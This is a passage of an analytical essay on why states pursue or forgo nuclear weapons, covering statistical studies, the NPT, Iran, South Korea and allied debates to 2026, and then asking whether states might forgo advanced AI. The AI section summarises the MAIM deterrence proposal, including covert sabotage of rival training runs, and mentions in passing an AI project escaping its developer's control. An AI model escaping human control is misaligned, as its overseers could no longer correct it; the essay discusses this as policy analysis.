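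There are also very few programmes to compare. Jo and Gartzke date 12 starts to 1970 or later, five by treaty members (Iraq, Iran twice, Romania and Yugoslavia) and seven by non-members. Members outnumbered non-members for most of this period, so their yearly rate was still lower. But if Argentina and Brazil were excluded, because their leaders may never have decided to build a bomb, there would be five starts in each group. If only Iran's 1974 start were excluded, there would be four by members and seven by non-members. A few archival discoveries could therefore noticeably change the estimate.

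The treaty may also have opposing effects. Gartzke and Kroenig report a finding that technical help from the IAEA, which supports the peaceful nuclear energy promised in Article IV, raises the probability of proliferation. Comparing members with non-members does not separate any such effect from that of the inspections.

### Latency and reversal

Most of these models treat proliferation as a path in one direction, which leaves out the states that turned back. Mattiacci and Jones instead used a multistate model, which estimates a separate risk for each possible move. A state without a programme may start one, and a state with a programme may get the bomb or give up. The model therefore allows the same condition to make two opposite moves more likely.

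Mattiacci and Jones found that latent states, which already have the materials and skills to build nuclear weapons, are more likely to pursue and acquire them but also more likely to reverse course. They explain that latency makes it easier to restart a programme later, so a state gives up less by stopping. This fits Levite's idea of hedging and the case of Brazil, which renounced nuclear explosions in 1990 but kept its enrichment plants. It fits South Korea less well, since the United States forced it to give up the plant that would have made it latent.

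Researchers could easily miss such an effect, as a calculation shows. Suppose that each year 1 percent of states without a programme start one and 5 percent of states with a programme stop. If nobody finishes a bomb, about one state in six will eventually have a programme. If latency doubles both rates, to 2 and 10 percent, the share is still one in six. Anyone who counted only the states with programmes each year would conclude that latency made no difference, even though governments were starting and stopping twice as often.

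Miller's finding that civilian nuclear energy does not make proliferation more likely does not necessarily conflict with this, because a power reactor is a weaker form of latency than an enrichment plant. According to a summary of his work from Harvard's Belfer Center, only Argentina had a working power reactor before it pursued nuclear weapons. If Argentina is not counted as having pursued them, there are no such cases.

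Mattiacci and Jones also found that the nonproliferation regime, meaning the NPT and the rules and institutions around it, discourages states from starting programmes but makes those with programmes less likely to give them up. One possible reason is that the regime deters all but the most determined governments from starting, the same selection effect that Miller described for sanctions. Another possible reason is that several governments ended their programmes before joining the treaty, so their reversals would count as having happened outside it.

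Levite concluded that outsiders should above all buy time. A hedging government has not made a final decision, so delay allows time for threats to fade and governments to change. Levite warned that some states might still resume weapons work.

### Predicting the next programme

If these theories are right about the causes of proliferation, they should help predict cases that the researcher did not use to build the model. A model that fails this test may fit the known cases only because the researcher tried enough variables. Bell tested the explanations in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) and found that most do not strongly explain past proliferation and even fewer improve predictions. He concluded that the statistical findings are more tentative than scholars usually think. Solingen agreed in her reply, *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*, that most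 quantitative studies explain the patterns weakly and fail to predict new cases.

Prediction is hard partly because nuclear weapons programmes are rare. In Jo and Gartzke's data, someone who forecast every year that no country would start a programme would be right 99.7 percent of the time. A much more useful model might catch 90 percent of starts and give a false alarm in only 5 percent of country-years without one. Across about 7,700 country-years, it would correctly warn of 22 starts but also give some 380 false alarms, so about 95 percent of its warnings would be wrong.

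A variable can therefore influence states' decisions and still be a poor predictor of which state will act next. Bell's result is stronger evidence against using these models to identify future proliferators than against the view that threats matter. Other researchers have built models specifically for forecasting. Kaplow and Gartzke (2016), in *Predicting Proliferation*, compared how well different theories predict cases outside the data used to fit the model. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, made "back-casts" of past years and found that adding social factors improved on predictions from technical factors alone. They judged the predictions against Singh and Way's classification of each state, so any mistakes in that classification also affected the test.

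Causes may also have changed. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Jeffrey Kaplow objects that most earlier models assume the same causes operated in 2010 as in 1945. Since 1945, nuclear technology has become easier to obtain, the Cold War has ended and the NPT has come into force. Estimating each period separately would allow for these changes, but it would divide about two dozen starts into even smaller groups.

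### Why regressions cannot choose between norms and security

In *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, Montgomery and Sagan (2009) criticised researchers for overlooking prestige and the power of bureaucracies, often measuring the nonproliferation regime badly, and seldom checking whether their results hold when nuclear programmes are dated differently. They also warned against applying the results hastily to policy. Sagan's domestic politics and norms models depend on bureaucracies and prestige, so a study that leaves these out can hardly test those models fairly. Rivalries and alliances are easier to count, which gives the security model an advantage.

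Even so, some results deserve confidence. Singh and Way found, as did Jo and Gartzke, that states are more likely to seek nuclear weapons when they face threats or have more economic or technical capacity. States without a great-power guarantee also seem more likely to seek them, although such guarantees can work through domestic politics as well as deterrence. NPT members pursue nuclear weapons less often than non-members. The direction of each relationship is more certain than its size, and it is still unclear how much NPT membership itself accounts for the difference.

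NPT membership is a poor measure of belief in a norm. It groups Sweden, where a large majority had come to oppose the bomb, with Libya, which was buying centrifuges. Because membership also brings inspections and the threat of penalties, a lower risk among members fits both the security model and the norms model.

A norm that nearly all governments share varies more between decades than between countries, but comparing decades does little to isolate its effect because many other things changed at the same time. New programmes became rarer after 1980, when more states were joining the NPT, but also after suppliers had tightened their rules and Congress had made sanctions more likely. With so few new programmes, a statistical model cannot reliably separate these influences.

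Equally threatened states inside and outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty are also hard to compare. India, Pakistan and Israel, which have never joined, all had dangerous rivals. Few treaty members resemble them closely, and several that faced serious threats, such as West Germany and South Korea, had American protection.

In a dataset, Japan's entry for 1970 would show a nuclear-armed neighbour, an American guarantee, a signature on the NPT and no weapons programme. The entry would be the same whether Prime Minister Satō thought nuclear weapons were wrong or only knew that voters did.

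## 2022–2026: attacks on non-nuclear states and doubts about US protection

Threats and security guarantees changed quickly from 2022, which made it easier to separate the effects of norms from those of interests. Russia invaded Ukraine, which had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Israel and the United States bombed Iran, a member of the NPT, in 2025 and again in 2026. Many US allies came to doubt that the United States would defend them. The NPT's rules stayed the same, so these years are a rough test of what had kept governments from building nuclear weapons.

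### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What governments should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Threatened states look for a nuclear ally or, if they cannot find one, a bomb | Exposed states do neither |
| Alliance coercion | Allies hold back while they still have protection to lose, and waver once they expect to lose it anyway | Allies that have given up on US protection still obey the United States |
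| Domestic politics | Policy changes with governments and coalitions, even when the threat does not | Rival parties follow the same nuclear policy in office |
| Norms | Restraint outlasts the rise in danger, and governments that want options present them as lawful | Governments openly claim a right to the bomb, or leave the NPT |

On Debs and Monteiro's theory, a weak state without an ally may forgo nuclear weapons only because it fears an attack before its bomb is ready, so its restraint is little evidence of what it wants.

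The period since 2022 is also a short test, because a weapons programme takes years and governments hide the early stages. Historians needed decades to establish what Park Chung-hee had approved in South Korea, so a secret decision made in 2025 might not come to light for a long time.

### Russia's war and its neighbours

Since the invasion, Russia has used nuclear threats to discourage Western countries from helping Ukraine. In *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), Liviu Horovitz and Jonas Schneider of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) describe this as using an arsenal to shield a conventional war of aggression.

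Other governments could conclude from the war that they need nuclear weapons, since Ukraine had none and Russia invaded it. They could also conclude that an alliance is enough protection, since Poland and the Baltic states had no nuclear weapons either and Russia did not invade them, presumably because they belonged to NATO.

Finland and Sweden acted on the lesson about alliances by joining NATO, Finland in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, after decades of staying out. Sweden had once planned for a bomb, but this time it sought nuclear-armed allies, as the security model predicts for a state that cannot match a strong rival alone.

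Ukraine has a stronger motive for a bomb than almost any other country. In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or an alliance such as NATO, then said it was not building a bomb. Almost every explanation of why states forgo nuclear weapons fits Ukraine's restraint. Russia could strike a weapons plant, a nuclear programme would put at risk the Western arms Ukraine depends on, and Ukraine bases its claim to foreign support partly on Russia having broken international rules.

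### Iran stops short of a bomb, 2003–2025

Iran had worked on nuclear weapons before it began hedging. In a 2015 assessment reproduced in USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. The work did not go beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring some of the necessary skills. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

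American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted the programme because of international pressure. The timing of the halt is also consistent with a fear of invasion, since the United States had just overthrown Saddam Hussein in neighbouring Iraq.

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It kept its enrichment plants but sent nearly all its enriched uranium to Russia and accepted unusually extensive inspections. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. This freed Iran to produce highly enriched uranium and better centrifuges, as Bunn (2026) notes in *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*.

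The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. If all of it were at 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs at the agency's usual figure of 25 kilograms each. Enriching natural uranium to 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent, so a small plant could do the remaining enrichment.

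Even so, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told senators in 2025 that American intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. She added that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Antiwar.com quotes her testimony in *US Intelligence Says Iran Is 'Not Building a Nuclear Weapon'*.

Hedging gave Iran something to bargain with, but it did not deter an attack. Iran had come close enough to a bomb to alarm Israel and the United States, but it had neither a finished weapon nor an ally willing to fight on its behalf. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, this is the most dangerous position for a state.

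### The attacks and the loss of inspections

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency planned to inspect it on 13 June. Israel started bombing Iran that morning, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June.

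The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. They also interrupted one of the IAEA's largest inspection efforts. Inspectors had been making hundreds of visits a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* The agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with it.

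In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. That autumn the UN Security Council's earlier resolutions against Iran came back into force. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution asking it to account for its uranium. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

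On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, beginning a longer war. In March Gabbard reported in written testimony that Iran had not tried to rebuild its enrichment capability since the first strikes. AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026) pointed out that this contradicted Trump's justification for the war.

The United States and Iran reached a preliminary deal in June, after Khamenei's death. Iran reaffirmed that it would never build or acquire nuclear weapons, and the two governments gave themselves sixty days to negotiate limits on its programme, according to Davenport (2026) in *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*. They soon disagreed about what they had accepted. The head of the IAEA expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran would admit them only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear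 boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

In November the United States and Iran still had no final deal. The United States wanted Iran to give up its enriched uranium, but the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that the uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

### Iran's standing in late 2026

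The IAEA can no longer give the assurance about Iran that safeguards are meant to provide. On 10 June 2026 its board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to restate that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations. In the same resolution, the board said the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons. It did not at that point send the Security Council the formal report that a finding of non-compliance requires.

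In the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to Murphy (2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The IAEA said in a confidential report that it did not know where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*). Before the second war, satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium. The agency has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it cannot tell how many centrifuges Iran has.

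Iran was still a member of the NPT in late November 2026. Members of parliament had submitted a withdrawal bill in September, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) reported that, two months later, the head of parliament's security committee said several bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the authorities. Under Article X, withdrawal would take effect three months after Iran gave notice.

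The bills may be a bargaining tool, since threatening to leave the NPT would harm Iran less than leaving it. They also reflect a real dispute, which Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes as intense, both in Iranian society and among those in power. The attacks have given advocates of a bomb a better argument, but it is not clear that they have won the debate.

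In Gerzhoy's theory, successful coercion requires a believable promise as well as a threat. In the 1970s, the United States could offer South Korea's President Park continued protection if he gave up his plutonium plant. It had no alliance to offer Iran, and it had abandoned the 2015 deal while Iran was keeping to the limits. The attacks on Iran destroyed much of what it could use to make bomb material, but probably made American promises harder to believe.

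Norms have somewhat influenced what Iran says. It has not claimed a right to nuclear weapons, and it renewed its pledge not to build them after two attacks. At the IAEA, it argued that blaming Iran for the lost inspections meant blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). This language also serves Iran's interests by appealing to governments that opposed the strikes. Without inspections, nobody outside Iran can be sure that it is keeping the pledge.

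### A third failed Review Conference

NPT members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. They failed to agree on one in 2015, 2022 and the spring of 2026, the first time that three review conferences in a row had ended without agreement.

The conference's president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, tried to avoid this by circulating a short draft of general principles after only ten days. Delegations put their disputed points back in. On the last day Do offered a new draft that dropped or softened language on nuclear sharing, North Korea and Russian attacks on Ukrainian nuclear plants. The United States insisted on a passage about Iran's programme and Iran refused to let the text single it out, so Do withdrew the draft. Goodman (2026) observes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the previous two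 conferences had also broken down over a single regional issue.

Horovitz and Schneider argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is in better health than its review conferences suggest. They see its core as a strategic exchange in which each state gives up the bomb, expecting its peers to do the same. They regard disarmament and peaceful nuclear energy as additions that dominate the speeches but matter less to defence policy. Most delegations would have accepted a weak text to avoid another failure, and they used their closing statements to stress the treaty's value. Of the more than twenty states that have considered acquiring the bomb since 1970, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have it today.

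Closing statements are weak evidence, because states can praise a treaty without committing to anything. Which countries are now debating a bomb is better evidence. They are mostly US allies, which complain less than others about the slow pace of disarmament. Nuclear powers are now moving away from disarmament. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026, Trump has announced a return to nuclear testing, and France plans a larger arsenal. The countries reconsidering are those that fear Russia, China or North Korea, as the security model predicts. If states held back mainly in exchange for disarmament under Article VI, the countries angriest about these steps should be reconsidering instead.

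The case for the NPT's resilience depends on conditions that may not last. Even Horovitz and Schneider think the treaty could collapse if Russia and China increasingly use their nuclear arsenals to shield expansion by force while American leadership declines. Just Security's *In 2026, a Growing Risk of Nuclear Proliferation* (2026) is more pessimistic, warning that the system is already in danger of collapse and that several countries besides Iran are likely to move closer to weapons. Five European states gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which suggests that near-universal praise for the NPT might not keep a frightened government in it.

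### South Korea gets closer to a bomb and promises not to build one

Most South Koreans have favoured a national bomb for years. The Asan Institute, a research organisation in Seoul, found 76 percent support in 2025. Support is much lower when survey questions mention the consequences. In a 2023 survey by the Korea Institute for National Unification, it fell from about 60 percent to below 40 percent when the question mentioned a consequence such as economic sanctions or the end of the American alliance. The lower figure is closer to a judgement on the choice a government would face.

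In January 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol said publicly that South Korea could build its own weapons if the North Korean threat grew. In April he and President Biden issued the Washington Declaration, in which South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT and the United States promised closer consultation on nuclear planning and more visible deployments, including a visit by a submarine armed with nuclear missiles. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation*, a study of American expert opinion, finds that the declaration tempered the debate in Seoul but did not end it.

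South Korea's next government asked for technology as well as reassurance. In October 2025 President Lee Jae Myung and Trump agreed that South Korea could build nuclear-powered submarines. The United States has also agreed to let it enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel for civilian purposes. In 1975, by contrast, American officials had warned South Korea that going ahead with a reprocessing plant would put a reactor loan and the alliance at risk.

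South Korea's defence procurement agency approved the basic plan for the submarines on 6 November 2026. The project is to start in 2027, and the navy should receive the first boat in the late 2030s. According to Bahk (2026) in *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval*, South Korea still has no agreement with the United States on fuel. It wants one under the section of American law that covers military nuclear cooperation. The two countries have held only one vice-ministerial meeting, and the Democrats, who have just won control of Congress, may examine any deal closely.

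South Korea's submarines would run on low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for bombs. The NPT does not forbid naval reactors, but inspectors have more difficulty tracking nuclear material aboard a warship than in a power station. Enrichment and reprocessing plants would bring South Korea closer to a bomb than the submarines would, giving it the latency that the United States denied it in the 1970s.

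To answer this concern, the government was preparing a bill in July 2026 that would forbid it to develop, make, possess or use nuclear weapons, according to Anadolu Agency's *South Korea to enshrine nuclear non-proliferation pledge in law* (2026). The pledge would be South Korea's first in domestic law and appears meant to reassure Washington. The same bill would speed up the submarine project.

This looks more like a trade than the coercion of the 1970s, although the United States has similar leverage because it controls the fuel. The norm also matters, because the technology is acceptable only if it comes with a promise not to build a bomb. The domestic politics model explains the change in tone from Yoon, a conservative, to Lee, whose party is more wary of a national bomb. Yet both presidents tried to get more from the United States without breaking with it. South Korean public support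 for a bomb has not produced a programme, whereas in Japan in the 1960s public opposition restrained a prime minister who was privately drawn to the weapon.

### Japan, Europe and Saudi Arabia

In Japan, the open question is more about whether to allow American nuclear weapons into the country than whether to build its own. The third of Japan's three non-nuclear principles forbids anyone to bring nuclear weapons into the country. In November 2025 Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae, who had criticised that principle before taking office, declined to tell parliament that her government would keep all three. Dropping the third would make it easier for American ships carrying nuclear weapons to visit, and would tie Japan more closely to the United States. Japan has long had enrichment and reprocessing plants, but Horovitz and Schneider see no sign that it plans to build a weapon.

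European governments have turned to France, whose new initiative began with Britain, Germany, Belgium, Denmark, Greece, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. Norway joined in May 2026. The partners consult on nuclear matters, take part in exercises and visit French nuclear sites, and French nuclear-capable aircraft may rotate through their bases. France keeps sole control of its weapons, and the partners treat the arrangement as an addition to American protection.

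Polish leaders have gone further in their public statements. In March 2025 Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that Poland should seek the most modern capabilities, including ones related to nuclear weapons. Politicians in Germany, Finland and Sweden have also asked whether their countries might need options that depend on neither the United States nor France. Horovitz and Schneider found no evidence of technical preparations in any of these countries. Joining the French initiative suggests that the governments want another protector in case the United States fails them. This is consistent with the security model, in which states look for another protector before they try to build a bomb.

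Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. Saudi Arabia has started a civilian nuclear programme and refused to rule out enriching uranium. In 2025 it signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan, a nuclear power, though it is unclear whether Pakistani nuclear weapons now protect it. Horovitz and Schneider think that the norm against proliferation never became established among America's partners in the Middle East, so they explain Saudi restraint by what Iran does and how far Riyadh trusts the United States.

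### Talk, hedging and decisions

In August 2026 Horovitz and Schneider knew of no US ally that had decided to build a bomb. News reports can easily obscure this by describing ministers' speeches, new enrichment plants and weapons programmes all as steps towards proliferation.

| Country | Talk | Nuclear capability | Known decision to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Zelensky's remark in 2024 | Power reactors, no known weapons preparations | None |
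| Iran | Calls in parliament to leave the NPT | Large stock of 60 percent uranium, now unaccounted for | None, but inspectors cannot check |
| South Korea | Yoon's statement in 2023, majorities in polls | American consent to enrichment and reprocessing | None |
| Japan | Dispute over the third principle | Enrichment and reprocessing plants built long ago | None |
| Poland | Tusk's speech in 2025 | No known weapons preparations | None |
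| Saudi Arabia | Promise in 2018 to match an Iranian bomb | Enrichment option kept open | None |

Talk of acquiring nuclear weapons supports the security model best, since every country listed has a dangerous neighbour or has recently been attacked. The absence of any decision to build them is harder to interpret. Supporters of the norms model can point out that restraint has lasted through several years of growing fear. But an allied government guided only by its security could also reasonably wait, since it still has American troops and promises, would need years to build a bomb and has seen what happened to Iran.

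South Korea's plans fit the coercion explanation more specifically, because the government is limiting its own options to get something that only the United States can supply. A better test of the norm would be an ally that had lost American protection, found no substitute and still refused to build a bomb, but no ally has yet been in that position.

### Whether the United States should let allies arm

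Some American strategists now question whether the United States should still oppose its allies getting nuclear weapons. They call the alternative "friendly proliferation", meaning that the United States would permit or even help certain allies to get them. Trump suggested something similar as a candidate in 2016, when he said that Japan and South Korea would inevitably get nuclear weapons and that this could be beneficial.

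One argument for allies having their own nuclear weapons dates from the 1950s, when Thomas Schelling and Albert Wohlstetter studied how separate British and French arsenals would affect Soviet calculations. An attacker who faces two independent decision-makers has to worry about both. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the United States would retaliate for an attack on an ally, and a 60 percent chance that the ally would retaliate with its own weapons. If the two decisions are independent, the chance that at least one retaliates is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4), or 80 percent.

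Other supporters argue from American interests. Before he became a senior Pentagon official, Elbridge Colby argued that the balance of power against China must sometimes take precedence over nonproliferation. Doug Bandow of the Cato Institute thinks that nuclear-armed Asian allies would reduce the burden on American forces. Robert Kelly, a specialist on Korea, argues that a bomb may be South Korea's best remaining answer to the North and to doubts about American protection. Much of this reasoning draws on Kenneth Waltz's 1981 claim that nuclear weapons make leaders more cautious.

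A task force of former officials and scholars from both American parties unanimously rejected the idea. The Belfer Center's *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy* records its conclusion that a bomb in the hands of any state, "friend or foe", would reduce American influence and make nuclear war more likely. President Johnson's committee had reached much the same view sixty years earlier. The task force instead wants the United States to strengthen its guarantees and allies to contribute more conventional forces and missile defences.

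Opponents also doubt that the United States could choose which countries get nuclear weapons. If it accepts a South Korean bomb, it will have more trouble persuading other governments that the rule against acquiring them applies to Iran or Saudi Arabia. Friendly governments can fall or change sides, but their weapons would remain. An ally with its own arsenal also has less reason to listen to Washington, so the policy would weaken the alliances it was meant to support. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, made a similar point in 1965.

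CSIS interviewed 42 experts at American think tanks and universities. Half opposed friendly proliferation, and 19 thought opinion had become more favourable to it over the past five or ten years. Specialists in nuclear weapons were more hostile than experts on grand strategy or particular regions, and CSIS found that the two groups seldom talked to each other. The interviews reflect the views of a small professional group. US policy has not adopted the supporters' view, and since taking office Colby has said the United States would "strenuously oppose" proliferation.

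The supporters' case is strongest for an ally that has already lost faith in American protection, since opposing its bomb might only alienate it further. But the United States would have to keep protecting the ally while it built the weapon. In the example above, the chance of retaliation rises from 50 to 80 percent only if the American commitment stays the same. If the United States uses the new arsenal as a reason to leave, the chance is 60 percent once the bomb is ready and zero while the ally is building it. North Korea, China or Russia would then have the same reason to strike early that Israel and the United States had in Iran.

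## Whether states might forgo advanced AI

People who want to limit advanced AI often point to nuclear weapons, which most states capable of building them decided to do without. Jet engines, radar, microwave ovens and electronic computers date from the same decade as the bomb. Robichaud notes in his essay for Asterisk that virtually every other invention of that era spread throughout the world, and he argues that nuclear weapons, as the exception, show that the spread of a powerful technology is not inevitable.

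The counterpart of nuclear restraint would be a state that could build the most advanced AI but does not try. The debate is mostly about superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang 2025) defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many proposals for controlling AI do not ask states to forgo it. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for regulating the most capable models through technical tests like those for aircraft. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026) uses "restraint" for an American promise not to threaten other countries' survival with AI, even if the United States became able to. This is closer to the nuclear powers' promises not to attack non-nuclear states than to Sweden's decision against a bomb.

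Few states can choose whether to forgo advanced AI, because few have the computing power to build it. Klyman and Piliero (2024) report in *AI and the A-bomb* that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the computing power needed to build AI models. A country that lacks enough chips and does not build advanced AI resembles Egypt in the 1960s, which had no reactor large enough to make plutonium for a bomb.

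### Chips and uranium

Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that nuclear inspectors focus on fissile material because a small laboratory can assemble a weapon undetected. AI's nearest equivalents to fissile material are advanced chips and the data centres that house them.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence for each transfer, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. A chip could also use signal delays to estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to tell which country it is in.

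*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) describes the nuclear non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get without them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of chips to China, and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Horowitz and Kahn add that AI has uses across the economy and that its strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's strategic position. They prefer to build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that is already widespread.

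Horowitz and Kahn's argument is strongest for finished models. A thief who copies a trained model has the complete product, while Libya bought centrifuge parts for years and never enriched any uranium for a bomb. The argument is weaker for uranium, which was never as scarce as they suggest. Sweden, for example, could extract its own from low-grade shale. Enrichment and reprocessing plants were the bottleneck, and controls on them remained useful even after the Khan network began selling the technology. Horowitz and Kahn also accept that superintelligence might give whoever builds it first a lasting advantage, though they consider the idea unproven. Chip controls could therefore help governments watch the few projects large enough to attempt superintelligence, even if they fail to stop the spread of ordinary AI, at least while such projects need huge data centres.

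Finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner is doing with it. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has a hard line between civilian and military use, which AI lacks. They overstate the nuclear line, since centrifuges serve both uses, but an inspector can measure whether uranium is enriched to 4 percent or 90 percent, and no comparable measurement exists for AI. An American bill of September 2026, which Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Testing for that requires a finished system, so a test could detect a violation only after the developer had built what the bill prohibits.

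### Safety without the capability

On the security model, a state will forgo advanced AI only if it can be safe without the technology. America's allies might rely on American AI as they rely on American nuclear weapons, with similar doubts about whether America would help them. The United States and China have no stronger state to protect them.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Andrei Gromyko, later the Soviet foreign minister, wrote that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, because he understood that Truman would not give up his. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues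 conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb.

The NPT also left the superpowers armed. Robichaud writes that they still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. Nearly every state that forwent nuclear weapons had an ally's protection, no dangerous rival, or little chance of finishing a bomb safely. None of these states was competing for first place, as the United States and China are in AI.

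Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could reassure its rivals instead. They identify two difficulties. A penalty for breaking a promise may look large now but trivial to a country that has gained overwhelming power. Governments also change, so rivals can infer little about a future government's intentions from the current one's good intentions. Reassurance is hardest if rivals are certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage, and easier if they doubt that such an advantage is possible or expect to catch up later.

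A believable promise of this kind could persuade a rival that it does not need to race. But the United States would keep the capability, and the rival would have to trust its word. Other governments have seen Russia give Ukraine security assurances in 1994 and then invade it in 2014 and 2022.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect threats to restrain states where promises fail. They predict that states will sabotage any rival's AI project that seems likely to give the rival dominance or to escape the rival's control, and that the prospect of sabotage will deter such projects. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

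The proposed methods start with spying on developers. A state might then use insiders or hackers to sabotage a training run without the owner noticing, openly attack a data centre's power or cooling, and, as a last resort, bomb it. Burying data centres would protect them from missiles but not from insiders or hackers, and construction would take three to five times as long.

MAIM does not require states to give up advanced AI. Rivals would still compete in commercial and military AI, but would hold back from a bid for superintelligence that could give one of them lasting control. The non-proliferation part of the strategy is meant to keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists and other rogue actors, so it offers little guidance on why a major power would refrain.

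Mutual assured destruction deters states from using weapons they already have, whereas MAIM must stop a project before it succeeds, so preventive attacks are a closer parallel. Examples include Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026. None of those countries had nuclear weapons. The United States seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s but let China finish its bomb. On Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, a state would bomb American or Chinese data centres only if it feared the AI more than a war with a nuclear power.

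Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary, since cyberattacks are cheaper and less provocative. But if a developer mistakes the hidden attacks they recommend for a software fault, it will repair the fault and try again. The threat of sabotage can deter a developer only if it knows that a rival is able and willing to interfere, and revealing this may help the developer fix the weakness in its defences.

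Coercion also needs a promise that the attacks will stop if the target complies. One proposal is to use inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary services, perhaps with AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. This would resemble the mutual inspections between Argentina and Brazil more than a balance of terror. Attacks and inspections can conflict, however. The strikes on Iran destroyed enrichment plants but also ended most of the inspections.

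Researchers disagree widely about how likely such attacks are, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who consider them most likely. A protector has milder ways to coerce an ally, such as withholding chips, much as the United States threatened to withhold a reactor loan from South Korea.

### Who would lose from stopping

A nuclear arsenal costs money and earns none. In Sweden, the armed services came to see the bomb as competing for their own budgets. AI companies, by contrast, have products to sell. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the building of AI infrastructure the most expensive bet of its kind in history, with roughly 40 percent of the stock market tied to it.

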